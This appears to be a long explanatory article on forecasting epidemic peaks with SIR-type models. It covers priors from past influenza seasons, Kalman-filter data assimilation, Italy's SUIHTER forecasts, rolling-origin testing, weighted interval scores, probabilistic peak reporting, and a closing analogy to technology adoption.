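The share of infections that lead to a hospital admission is the share that are reported multiplied by the share of reported cases that are admitted. An infection survey helps estimate the share that are reported. Researchers swab a random sample of people, with or without symptoms, and compare the estimated number of infections with the official case count. But early in an outbreak, a survey finds few infections. If 0.1% of people are infected, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten positives, and the 95% interval for the true share will run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. People can also test positive after they have stopped being infectious, so researchers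 need to estimate how long people keep testing positive to convert positive swabs into new infections.

Hospital records supply the second factor, but delays distort it. Suppose that patients enter hospital a week after a positive test and cases are growing at 0.2 per day. Today's admissions then come from last week's cases, which were only a quarter as numerous as today's, so dividing today's admissions by today's cases makes the disease look four times milder than it is. Doctors who see only the sickest patients overestimate severity. For Omicron, the evidence on severity became strong enough to correct the Warwick model only after the peak.

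Without an infection survey, a forecaster can use deaths to estimate the share of infections that are detected. *SUIHTER* divides the fatality rate among all infected people by the rate among detected cases. Its starting values for 20 August 2020 imply rates of 1.2% and 2.1%, so Italy had detected about 57% of current infections. The 1.2% came from earlier antibody studies, adjusted for the ages of Italians. If the true rate had been 0.8%, the detected share would have been 38%.

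### Peaks from past seasons

Influenza returns every winter, so forecasters also know roughly how large its peaks are and when they usually come. *Forecasting seasonal influenza with a state-space SIR model* (Osthus and colleagues, 2017) used that history as a prior. According to Murph and colleagues, Osthus's team developed the method because two SIR curves could fit the early data almost identically but have peaks that differed by 30% of the population.

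Osthus and colleagues used past seasons to put a prior on the peak itself. A conventional prior covers β and γ, and reasonable-looking values of those rates can imply an absurd peak. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the peaks of past seasons. The average peak size was 1.4% of people infected, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and the average date was in the 18th week after the start of October, with a standard deviation of four weeks. For each peak drawn from this distribution, the size determines R0, and the date then determines γ. The data so far determine how much weight each combination receives.

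Osthus and colleagues report that their forecasts did better than the alternatives on several measures, but that the results depended critically on the prior. A season that peaked at 4% would be more than four standard deviations above average, so the prior would keep the forecast low until the data were very strong. Lu and Meyer (2020) found a similar limit in *Forecasting Flu Activity in the United States*, which compared several statistical methods over 18 seasons. A method that did not model how flu activity depends on activity in recent weeks forecast peak size best in seasons with a standard curve, but another method did better in the rest.

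Murph and colleagues later adapted the Osthus model to use the peak of incidence instead of prevalence. In a test on the 2010–11 season, the new version had a narrower prediction interval with 13 weeks of data, and the two versions were similar with 22. One season is too little to show whether the narrower interval was also more reliable.

The journal version, *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Modeling Applications* (2025), states that data on past peaks can help only with seasonal diseases, because an emerging pathogen has none. It cites work by McAndrew and colleagues that constrains a model with both historical data and people's predictions of the peak. Modelers could use such predictions for a new disease, but the people making them would have no past peaks to learn from either.

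Swedish influenza forecasts show this difference for peak timing but not for peak size. *Evaluation of Nowcasting for Detecting and Predicting Local Influenza Epidemics, Sweden, 2009–2014* rates the predicted peak date as poor for the 2009 pandemic and acceptable to excellent for the next four winters. The method predicted the right intensity category for the pandemic but the wrong one for two of the four later winters.

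### Updating the model every week

In 2012, Jeffrey Shaman and Alicia Karspeck combined an influenza model with a Kalman filter, a tool borrowed from weather forecasting, where the procedure is known as data assimilation. Shaman, Karspeck and colleagues (2013), in *Real-Time Influenza Forecasts during the 2012–2013 Season*, describe how it works:

1. Start 200 simulated epidemics with different numbers of susceptible and infectious people and different parameters.
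2. Run them all forward to the next weekly observation.
3. Move the simulated case counts towards the observed one, and adjust the susceptible people and parameters to match.
4. Repeat this each week, then run all 200 simulations to the end of the season to get a range of possible peaks.

The third step uses correlations among the simulations. In the version given by Hao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Combining data assimilation of states and parameters for more precise infectious disease prediction*, the adjustment to the number of susceptible people in one simulation is

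$$S_{\text{new}}=S+\frac{\operatorname{cov}(S,y)}{\operatorname{var}(y)+\sigma^2}\,(y_{\text{obs}}-y)$$

where y is the simulated count, y_obs is the observed count and σ² is the variance of the observation error. If simulations with more susceptible people tend to have more cases, a higher count than expected raises S. A large observation error makes the adjustment smaller.

Early data remain ambiguous even with a filter. A high count may reflect more susceptible people or a higher transmission rate, and the filter divides the correction between them according to the mix of simulations it started with. The starting ranges therefore act as a prior. A filter also cannot make up for an important process missing from the model, as Eksin and colleagues found when they left out behaviour change.

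Shaman and colleagues made real-time weekly forecasts for 108 American cities during the 2012–13 season. They counted a forecast as accurate if its predicted peak was within one week of the actual peak. Accuracy rose from 19% to 74% over the season, although many of the later forecasts were made after the peak. It was 63% with data up to 29 December, two to four weeks before most cities peaked. At that point, the best method based on past seasons alone was right about half as often, so the transmission model had added information.

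Some forecasts were right as much as nine weeks ahead. Forecasts were generally more accurate when their simulations produced a narrow spread of peak dates, so the spread gave some indication of which forecasts to trust. But Chicago, Phoenix and New Orleans never had good forecasts, and the model's output often indicated that a peak had passed when cases were still rising.

Converting the data to infections caused problems. The forecasts combined laboratory results with Google Flu Trends, which estimated illness from internet searches. Heavy news coverage seems to have inflated searches that winter, and more severe strains probably sent more people to the doctor. With the conversion factor fixed, estimated infections exceeded the population in 17 cities. Forecasts were less accurate in cities with high totals and generally underestimated outbreak size there. *Forecasting influenza outbreak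 dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data* describes the same sensitivity to the assumed share of infections observed.

A forecast could also match the peak in the Google figures and miss the real one. In the official regional data, influenza peaked in the last week of December in nine of ten regions, while the Google-based series for the regions peaked in January.

Other tests give a mixed picture of how early such forecasts become useful:

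- *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* covers 13 sets of forecasts from nine teams. Only one had the national peak within a week of the right date in early December, and two did later that month.
- *Forecasting Peaks of Seasonal Influenza Epidemics* reports that forecasts for 2007–08 settled five to six weeks before the peak. Starting the fit with data from August to October did not improve them and sometimes made them worse.
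- In *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, a filter with climate data put Hong Kong's peak within a week of the right date 78% of the time at a lead of one week and 57% at four weeks.

Climate data may improve forecasts only a little in the United States. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2017), in *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast*, found that 3.8% more forecasts of the peak week made one to four weeks ahead were accurate when humidity was included.

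Filtered forecasts can still change with every new observation. *Improved Discrimination of Influenza Forecast Accuracy Using Consecutive Predictions* gives two examples from late 2014. The predicted peak for Cary, North Carolina, changed considerably from week to week in both size and date, while successive forecasts for Indianapolis were much more similar.

The good results for influenza do not apply directly to a new pathogen. Shaman and colleagues and Osthus and colleagues both excluded the 2009 pandemic period from the seasons they used. Hao and colleagues tested a filter on the first COVID-19 wave in 29 Chinese regions. Three days before the peak, its predictions were within three days of the actual peak day in more than 70% of the regions. But a forecast made that day would also have counted as correct if it had named the current day as the peak.

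### Italy's second wave

The strongest evidence that an SIR-type model can predict a peak for a new disease comes from SUIHTER, named for its seven groups: susceptible, undetected, isolated at home, hospitalised, threatened (in intensive care), extinct (dead) and recovered. Italy published daily figures that matched most of these groups, so the fit used more than case counts. The transmission rate could change whenever restrictions changed, and the forecast extended the rate's latest trend in a straight line.

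*SUIHTER* tested the model on autumn 2020 using four data windows, which all started on 20 August and ended on 9 November, 18 November, 23 November and 3 December. The peaks had passed by 3 December. *A Mathematical Dashboard for the Analysis of Italian COVID-19 Epidemic Data* (Parolini, Ardenghi and colleagues, 2021) gives the forecasts for the first three end dates. The figures are numbers of patients in hospital at one time, with intensive care counted separately.

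| Forecast date | Hospital peak | Date | Intensive-care peak | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 33,176 | 19 November | 3,618 | 19 November |
| 18 November | 34,639 | 22 November | 3,989 | 25 November |
| 23 November | 34,527 | 23 November | Not given | 24 November |
| Actual | 34,697 | 23 November | 3,823 | 25 November |

Two weeks ahead, the model underestimated both peaks by about 5% and put them four to six days too early. Parolini and colleagues report that errors within a week of the peak were below 1% in size and one day in timing. That is true of the hospital forecasts, but the intensive-care forecast of 18 November was 4% too high. These errors are still very small compared with those in Japan or England. The model also did much better than a parabola fitted to the last ten days, and was more accurate for most quantities than a method that reused the shape of Italy's first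 wave.

The task was easier than predicting a peak during exponential growth. In the smoothed data, daily new cases rose fastest on 24 October and peaked on 13 November, four days after the first cut-off. The number of patients in hospital was still rising on 9 November, but it had been rising more slowly since about 4 November. Hospital numbers follow infections with a delay, so much of what the model had to predict was already under way.

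Italy had also restricted shops, restaurants and sport from 26 October and imposed stricter rules on 6 November. The published transmission and removal rates, estimated later from the full data, imply that the basic reproduction number fell from about 1.4 in the second half of October to 1.1 in the period ending 9 November. Extending that decline in a straight line takes the number below 1 about five days after the cut-off. The method would therefore have produced an early peak even if the supply of susceptible people had been almost unlimited.

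Most of the population was still susceptible. *SUIHTER* estimates that about 4.1 million people caught the virus between 20 August and 15 January, which brings the total including the first wave to less than 12% of the population. The peak therefore came from falling transmission, and a shortage of susceptible people contributed little. The model succeeded because transmission kept falling for long enough. The same extrapolation would have been wrong if Italians had become less cautious in mid-November.

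This also helps explain why the model could not predict the peak from data ending more than 30 days before it. On 24 October, 30 days before the hospital peak, new cases were growing at their fastest rate and the restrictions of 26 October had not begun. A forecaster would have had to predict both the government's decisions and people's response to them. The result is therefore compatible with Castro and colleagues' argument that the turning point of a growing epidemic cannot be forecast precisely.

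All of these tests were retrospective, so the researchers knew how the wave had ended when they chose the periods over which transmission could change and the rule for extending it. That knowledge can make the test easier than a live forecast, even if they didn't tune either choice to the outcome. The cut-offs also all come from one national wave, so the forecasts amount to one successful prediction repeated at different distances from the peak.

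Parolini and colleagues then used another kind of outside evidence, data on the Alpha variant. A survey in early February 2021 found that Alpha caused 17.8% of Italian infections, and a separate study estimated that it spread 37% more easily than the older virus. If each case of the older virus was causing 0.95 new ones, each Alpha case would cause 1.3, so a new wave could already be growing while total cases were nearly flat. When they added the variant to the model, a run starting on 20 February produced the rise that began late that month. They published three scenarios, with different restrictions, for the following period.

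## How should a forecaster test and report dependence on the window?

The Italian forecasts are easy to judge because they came from three cut-off dates and the real peak is known. A forecaster can build a similar record during an outbreak with a rolling-origin test, which means refitting the model at successive past cut-off dates and scoring each forecast on the data that followed.

### Running the test

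1. Define the target and fix the rules. "Peak" might mean the highest seven-day average of hospital admissions in the next 12 weeks. Write down the priors, the parameter limits and the assumption about future transmission before looking at any results.
2. Choose a series of past cut-off dates, such as the last eight Sundays. For each one, recover the data as they stood that day, refit the model and save all the simulated outcomes.
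3. Repeat every fit with several start dates.
4. Plot the predicted peak size and peak date against the cut-off date, with prediction intervals and a separate line for each start date.
5. At each cut-off, look for other parameter combinations that fit almost as well, and record the peaks they predict.
6. Score the forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and compare them with a simple baseline, such as a forecast that cases will stay at their latest level.

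The plot of peak size usually needs a logarithmic scale. For example, Nishiura's predicted peak for Japan would fall from over 200 million cases a week to under 2 million between two neighbouring points.

For step 5, the forecaster can fix one parameter, such as S0, at a series of values and refit the others each time. The values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval. If the interval for S0 runs from 10% to 90% of the population, the early data are compatible with peaks that differ about ninefold, and the forecaster should publish that range with the best fit.

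Before the peak, a forecaster can use this test to score short-term forecasts but not the predicted peak. The forecaster can test peak predictions on earlier waves or simulated outbreaks, or choose a target that can be checked sooner. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, suggest using the highest weekly count within a moving time window as the target. If that window covers the next four weeks, the highest count is known after four weeks, whether or not the wave has peaked.

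The scores should cover every cut-off date, not only those near a turning point. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, warn that a test restricted to turning points may reward models that regularly predict extreme changes, including when none occur. Reporting scores separately for each phase of the epidemic still helps, because a single average can hide differences in accuracy. In Karami and colleagues' comparison of fitting methods, least squares did well after the peak in real outbreaks but tended to be less accurate before it.

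### Using the data available at the time

Each fit should use the data as they stood on its cut-off date. Health agencies add late reports and correct errors afterwards, so a dip caused by missing reports may vanish from the revised data. A refit to the revised data would avoid a mistake that a forecaster would have made at the time. The final figures are better for scoring the forecasts because they are closer to what happened.

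Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, followed this approach for American influenza. They combined forecasts from many teams, giving more weight to teams with better recent scores. They calculated those scores from data available at the time, then judged the combined forecasts against figures reported by July 2025.

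A retrospective test should also use the model settings from the time of the forecast. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) reran the UK Health Security Agency's models with revised data and end-of-season settings. The reruns usually scored better than the original forecasts. The revisions changed the counts by an average of only 1.3% for COVID-19 and 4% for influenza, so the later settings may explain part of the improvement.

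*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that a neural network ranked fifth of 32 models for the 2023–24 season, ahead of CDC's combined forecast, which ranked eighth. It also reports that the network used finalised data, while the other teams had only unrevised data. Part of the network's lead may come from the better data.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by saving a dated copy of the data with each forecast. If no old copies exist, the forecaster should report that the test used revised data and probably makes the model look better than it was.

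### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Interval coverage is the share of observations that fall inside their prediction intervals. If 17 of 20 intervals contain the later count, coverage is 85%, which is too low for 95% intervals. *EpiFlow* calculates coverage separately for each date, as the share of places whose count fell inside the interval. This shows whether the misses are scattered or all come from the same surge.

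A forecaster can achieve high coverage just by making the intervals very wide. The interval score prevents this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for missing. For an interval from l to u that should contain the observation y with probability 1 − α, the score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0)$$

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines n such intervals with the error of the median forecast m:

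$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{n+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Lower interval scores are better. Suppose two forecasts both have a median of 1,000 hospital admissions next week, but one has an 80% interval of 800 to 1,200 and the other has one of 600 to 1,600. With α = 0.2, the score increases by 10 points for each admission by which the observed count falls outside the interval.

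| Actual admissions | WIS, narrow forecast | WIS, wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 60 | 100 |
| 1,300 | 193 | 167 |

In the second row, the narrow forecast's interval score is its width of 400 plus a penalty of 1,000. Its WIS is (150 + 140)/1.5, or 193. The narrow forecast is better than the wide one only when admissions stay close to 1,000.

The WIS also penalises near misses less than distant ones. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a count that turned out to be 190. The first gave a 5% chance of more than 118, and the second a 5% chance of more than 128. The second gets the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was closer. The logarithmic score, which uses only the probability given to the exact outcome, is slightly better for the first because its distribution was more spread out. If the counts were hospital beds needed, the second forecast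 would have led to better preparation.

The WIS is in the same units as the data, so large waves produce large scores. Evaluators therefore often divide a model's score by a baseline forecast's score. Scores also vary with how predictable the outbreak is. In *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* (2026), combined forecasts for COVID-19 and influenza generally got better (lower) scores where the data were more predictable by a separate measure. A low score may therefore be due to an easily predicted season as much as to a good model.

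### How accuracy falls with the forecast horizon

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of deaths between April 2020 and October 2021 from 28 models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. Errors, measured by the weighted interval score (WIS), were about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at 20 weeks were 2.9 to 4 times their errors at one week. The largest part of the increase came from forecasts that were too low, which suggests that the models had not allowed enough for new waves.

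The Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, had 39% less error than a baseline that held deaths at their latest level. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of the later counts, and those of individual models contained between 31% and 93%. But in the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, the models' forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling.

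Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, partly because a rise in cases gives advance warning of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million case forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Forecasts of rising cases were most common for weeks near the peak, so the models often predicted continued growth just as it was ending. CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated periods of low coverage.

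Some models had the opposite bias. In *The Disutility of SEIR Model Forecasts During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues checked a University of Texas model for the Austin area on 246 forecast dates. It tended to predict too many hospitalisations, especially further ahead and during surges. A forecaster therefore has to measure each model's bias rather than assume it matches that of other models.

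More recent evaluations also find that errors grow quickly. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) simulated 324 outbreaks, some with lockdowns or seasonal changes in mobility. They refitted 14 models every 20 days, using all the data up to that point. The table gives the average percentage error for five of them, excluding each model's worst 5% of forecasts.

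| Model | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 17% | 39% |
| SEIR with mobility data | 21% | 41% |
| SIR with a hospital group, true recovery rates supplied | 27% | 50% |
| SIR with a hospital group, recovery rates estimated | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the past seven days | 55% | 100% |

One extra week raised these models' errors by 64% to 129%. Supplying the true recovery rates helped only a little, perhaps because these two SIR models assumed constant transmission even when the simulated population changed its behaviour.

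For other diseases, the effect of forecasting further ahead varies. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (2026) found that errors in forecasts of mosquito numbers were about 20–40% higher two weeks ahead than one week ahead. The increase was modest for human cases of West Nile virus, which the study counted cumulatively, so each week's total was close to the previous week's.

The reliability of influenza forecasts can change considerably between seasons. In Frutos and colleagues' study, the 95% intervals of CDC's standard national ensemble contained 81% of the later counts in 2022–23, 91% in 2023–24 and 92% in 2024–25. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports less favourable results for CDC's ensemble, whose 90% intervals contained 86% of the counts in 2023–24 but only 76% in 2024–25. Frutos and colleagues left out the first weeks of each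 season, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Kennedy and colleagues found that influenza admissions in England were hardest to predict around the peak, even though the forecasts extended only 14 days ahead.

### What agreement between windows can show

If the predicted peak barely changes when the forecaster moves the window's start or cut-off date, the forecast does not depend heavily on a few unusual counts. But some agreement is inevitable because the windows overlap. Two 28-day windows that end a week apart share three-quarters of their data.

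Forecasts that share a wrong assumption can also agree. In Keeling and Dyson's simulated outbreak, half the population was susceptible and admissions peaked at 156 a day per 100,000 people. If a forecaster knows the infectious period and the share of infections that lead to admission, but assumes that everyone is susceptible, fits that end on day 15, 20 or 25 will all give nearly the same growth rate and a predicted peak of about 312. The plot will look stable even though every predicted peak is about twice the true peak.

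Varying the window cannot reveal this error, because the assumption is the same in every fit. The forecaster also needs to vary the assumptions, for example by changing S0 or by letting transmission fall. Comparing different models helps too. Béchade and colleagues found that the spread among their models' forecasts predicted the error of the combined forecast. Wide disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but close agreement is reassuring only if the models differ in the assumptions that affect the forecast.

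### Should forecasters stop predicting peaks?

Reis, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *The Quixotic Task of Forecasting Peaks of COVID-19*, argue that forecasters should focus on questions other than the peak. They fitted an SIR model with an added group for deaths to data from Austria, Germany, Italy and South Korea. Away from the peaks, its forecasts matched the data for 20 to 30 days. When the data ended ten or even five days before the peak, every forecast failed, predicting too many active cases and misplacing the peak by more than a month.

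Reis and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to changes in transmission shortly before the peak. Because infections take time to appear in the data, the fits recovered those changes only when the data extended at least 10 days past the peak in Austria and 15 days past it in Italy. They recommend projecting the epidemic under stated reductions in transmission. Of their own projections, those with the strongest reductions came closest to the real peaks.

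Short-term forecasts and conditional projections don't require the forecaster to predict how people will behave in two months. But forecasts that are accurate only away from peaks are less useful than they sound, because the forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a peak is near.

Some of the failures may also be due to the model, which allowed transmission to change only once. In the Italian fit that ended five days before the peak, that one change was a 77% increase, so the model could not also represent a later fall. *SUIHTER*, which extended a recent decline in transmission, predicted Italy's autumn hospital peak to within about 5% two weeks ahead.

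The proposal also leaves planners without an estimate of the peak, which Reis and colleagues acknowledge is valuable for planning health resources. A 14-day forecast can help a hospital manager arrange shifts, but not decide whether to start building a ward that will take two months to open. Conditional projections, such as the Warwick scenarios for Omicron, extend further, but the manager still has to judge how likely each condition is.

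### Reporting a peak as a probability distribution

To give planners a long-range answer without naming a single date, a forecaster can run the model forward many times, with different plausible parameters and different future changes in transmission, and count how often each outcome occurs. The table shows how 1,000 simulated epidemics over the next 12 weeks might turn out.

| Date of the highest daily admissions | Simulations | Probability |
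|---|---|---|
| Already past | 80 | 8% |
| Weeks 1–4 | 220 | 22% |
| Weeks 5–8 | 250 | 25% |
| Weeks 9–12 | 150 | 15% |
| No peak within 12 weeks | 300 | 30% |

The last row contains the simulations in which admissions are still rising when the period ends. Leaving them out would make the peak look earlier and more certain. Castro and colleagues forecast a 26% chance that confinement would produce a peak in Spain, which conveys this kind of uncertainty better than a single date.

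For peak size, the forecaster can report the highest number of admissions each simulation reaches within the 12 weeks, including those in which admissions are still rising at the end. The forecaster should label this as the maximum for the period, because the wave may peak later. The same simulations give the chance that admissions will exceed the hospitals' capacity, which may be the figure a planner needs most.

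Kennedy and colleagues use this kind of counting for short-term trends. If admissions rise by at least 20% over two weeks in 350 of 500 simulations, they report a 70% chance of an increase. At the national level, the direction they rated most likely was correct 63% of the time for influenza and 56% for COVID-19.

If the outcome depends on a policy decision, the forecaster should publish a separate table for each option. To combine the tables, the forecaster also needs a probability for each option. Suppose the chance of a peak within 12 weeks is 20% if schools stay open and 80% if they close. If the chance of closure is 40%, the overall chance of a peak is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80%, or 44%.

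The ranked probability score, which Kennedy and colleagues use for trends, can also score a table of peak dates. It compares the cumulative probability at each stage with what happened, and a lower score is better. The forecast above scores 0.10 if the peak comes in weeks 5–8 and 0.22 if there is no peak. A forecast that puts all its probability on weeks 5–8 scores 0 if the peak comes then and 0.50 if there is no peak.

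### Early logistic fits to technology adoption

The spread of a new product also often follows an S-shaped curve, and the ceiling of that curve is just as hard to estimate early on. Suppose smartphone ownership follows a logistic curve with an early growth rate of 0.5 per year and a ceiling of 80% of adults. Yearly surveys begin ten years before the curve is steepest, and each has a standard error of one percentage point. The table shows the approximate standard error of the fitted ceiling when the growth rate and timing are also unknown.

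| Ownership in the latest survey | Standard error of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 22% | About 100 percentage points |
| 40% | 19 points |
| 58% | 5 points |
| 70% | 2 points |

When ownership is at 22%, the data barely constrain the ceiling. At 40%, the number of new owners per year is already at its highest, but the 95% interval for the ceiling still runs from about 43% to more than 100%. The fit becomes precise only after growth has clearly slowed, even though these data do come from a logistic curve.

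Real adoption forecasts can also be too low. In 1997, the marketing researchers Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed that fitting a common adoption model often gives a ceiling close to the latest number of adopters, and that the estimates change systematically as data are added. A rolling-origin test can expose this pattern, as it can for an epidemic.

The epidemic mechanism does not apply to phone sales, and R0 and herd immunity have no direct meaning there. A person who buys a phone may keep recommending it for years, and there is no equivalent of the infectious period to measure. A price cut or a better version can increase the number of people who eventually buy, and no antibody test can identify those people. Market surveys and the sales history of similar products can help estimate their number.
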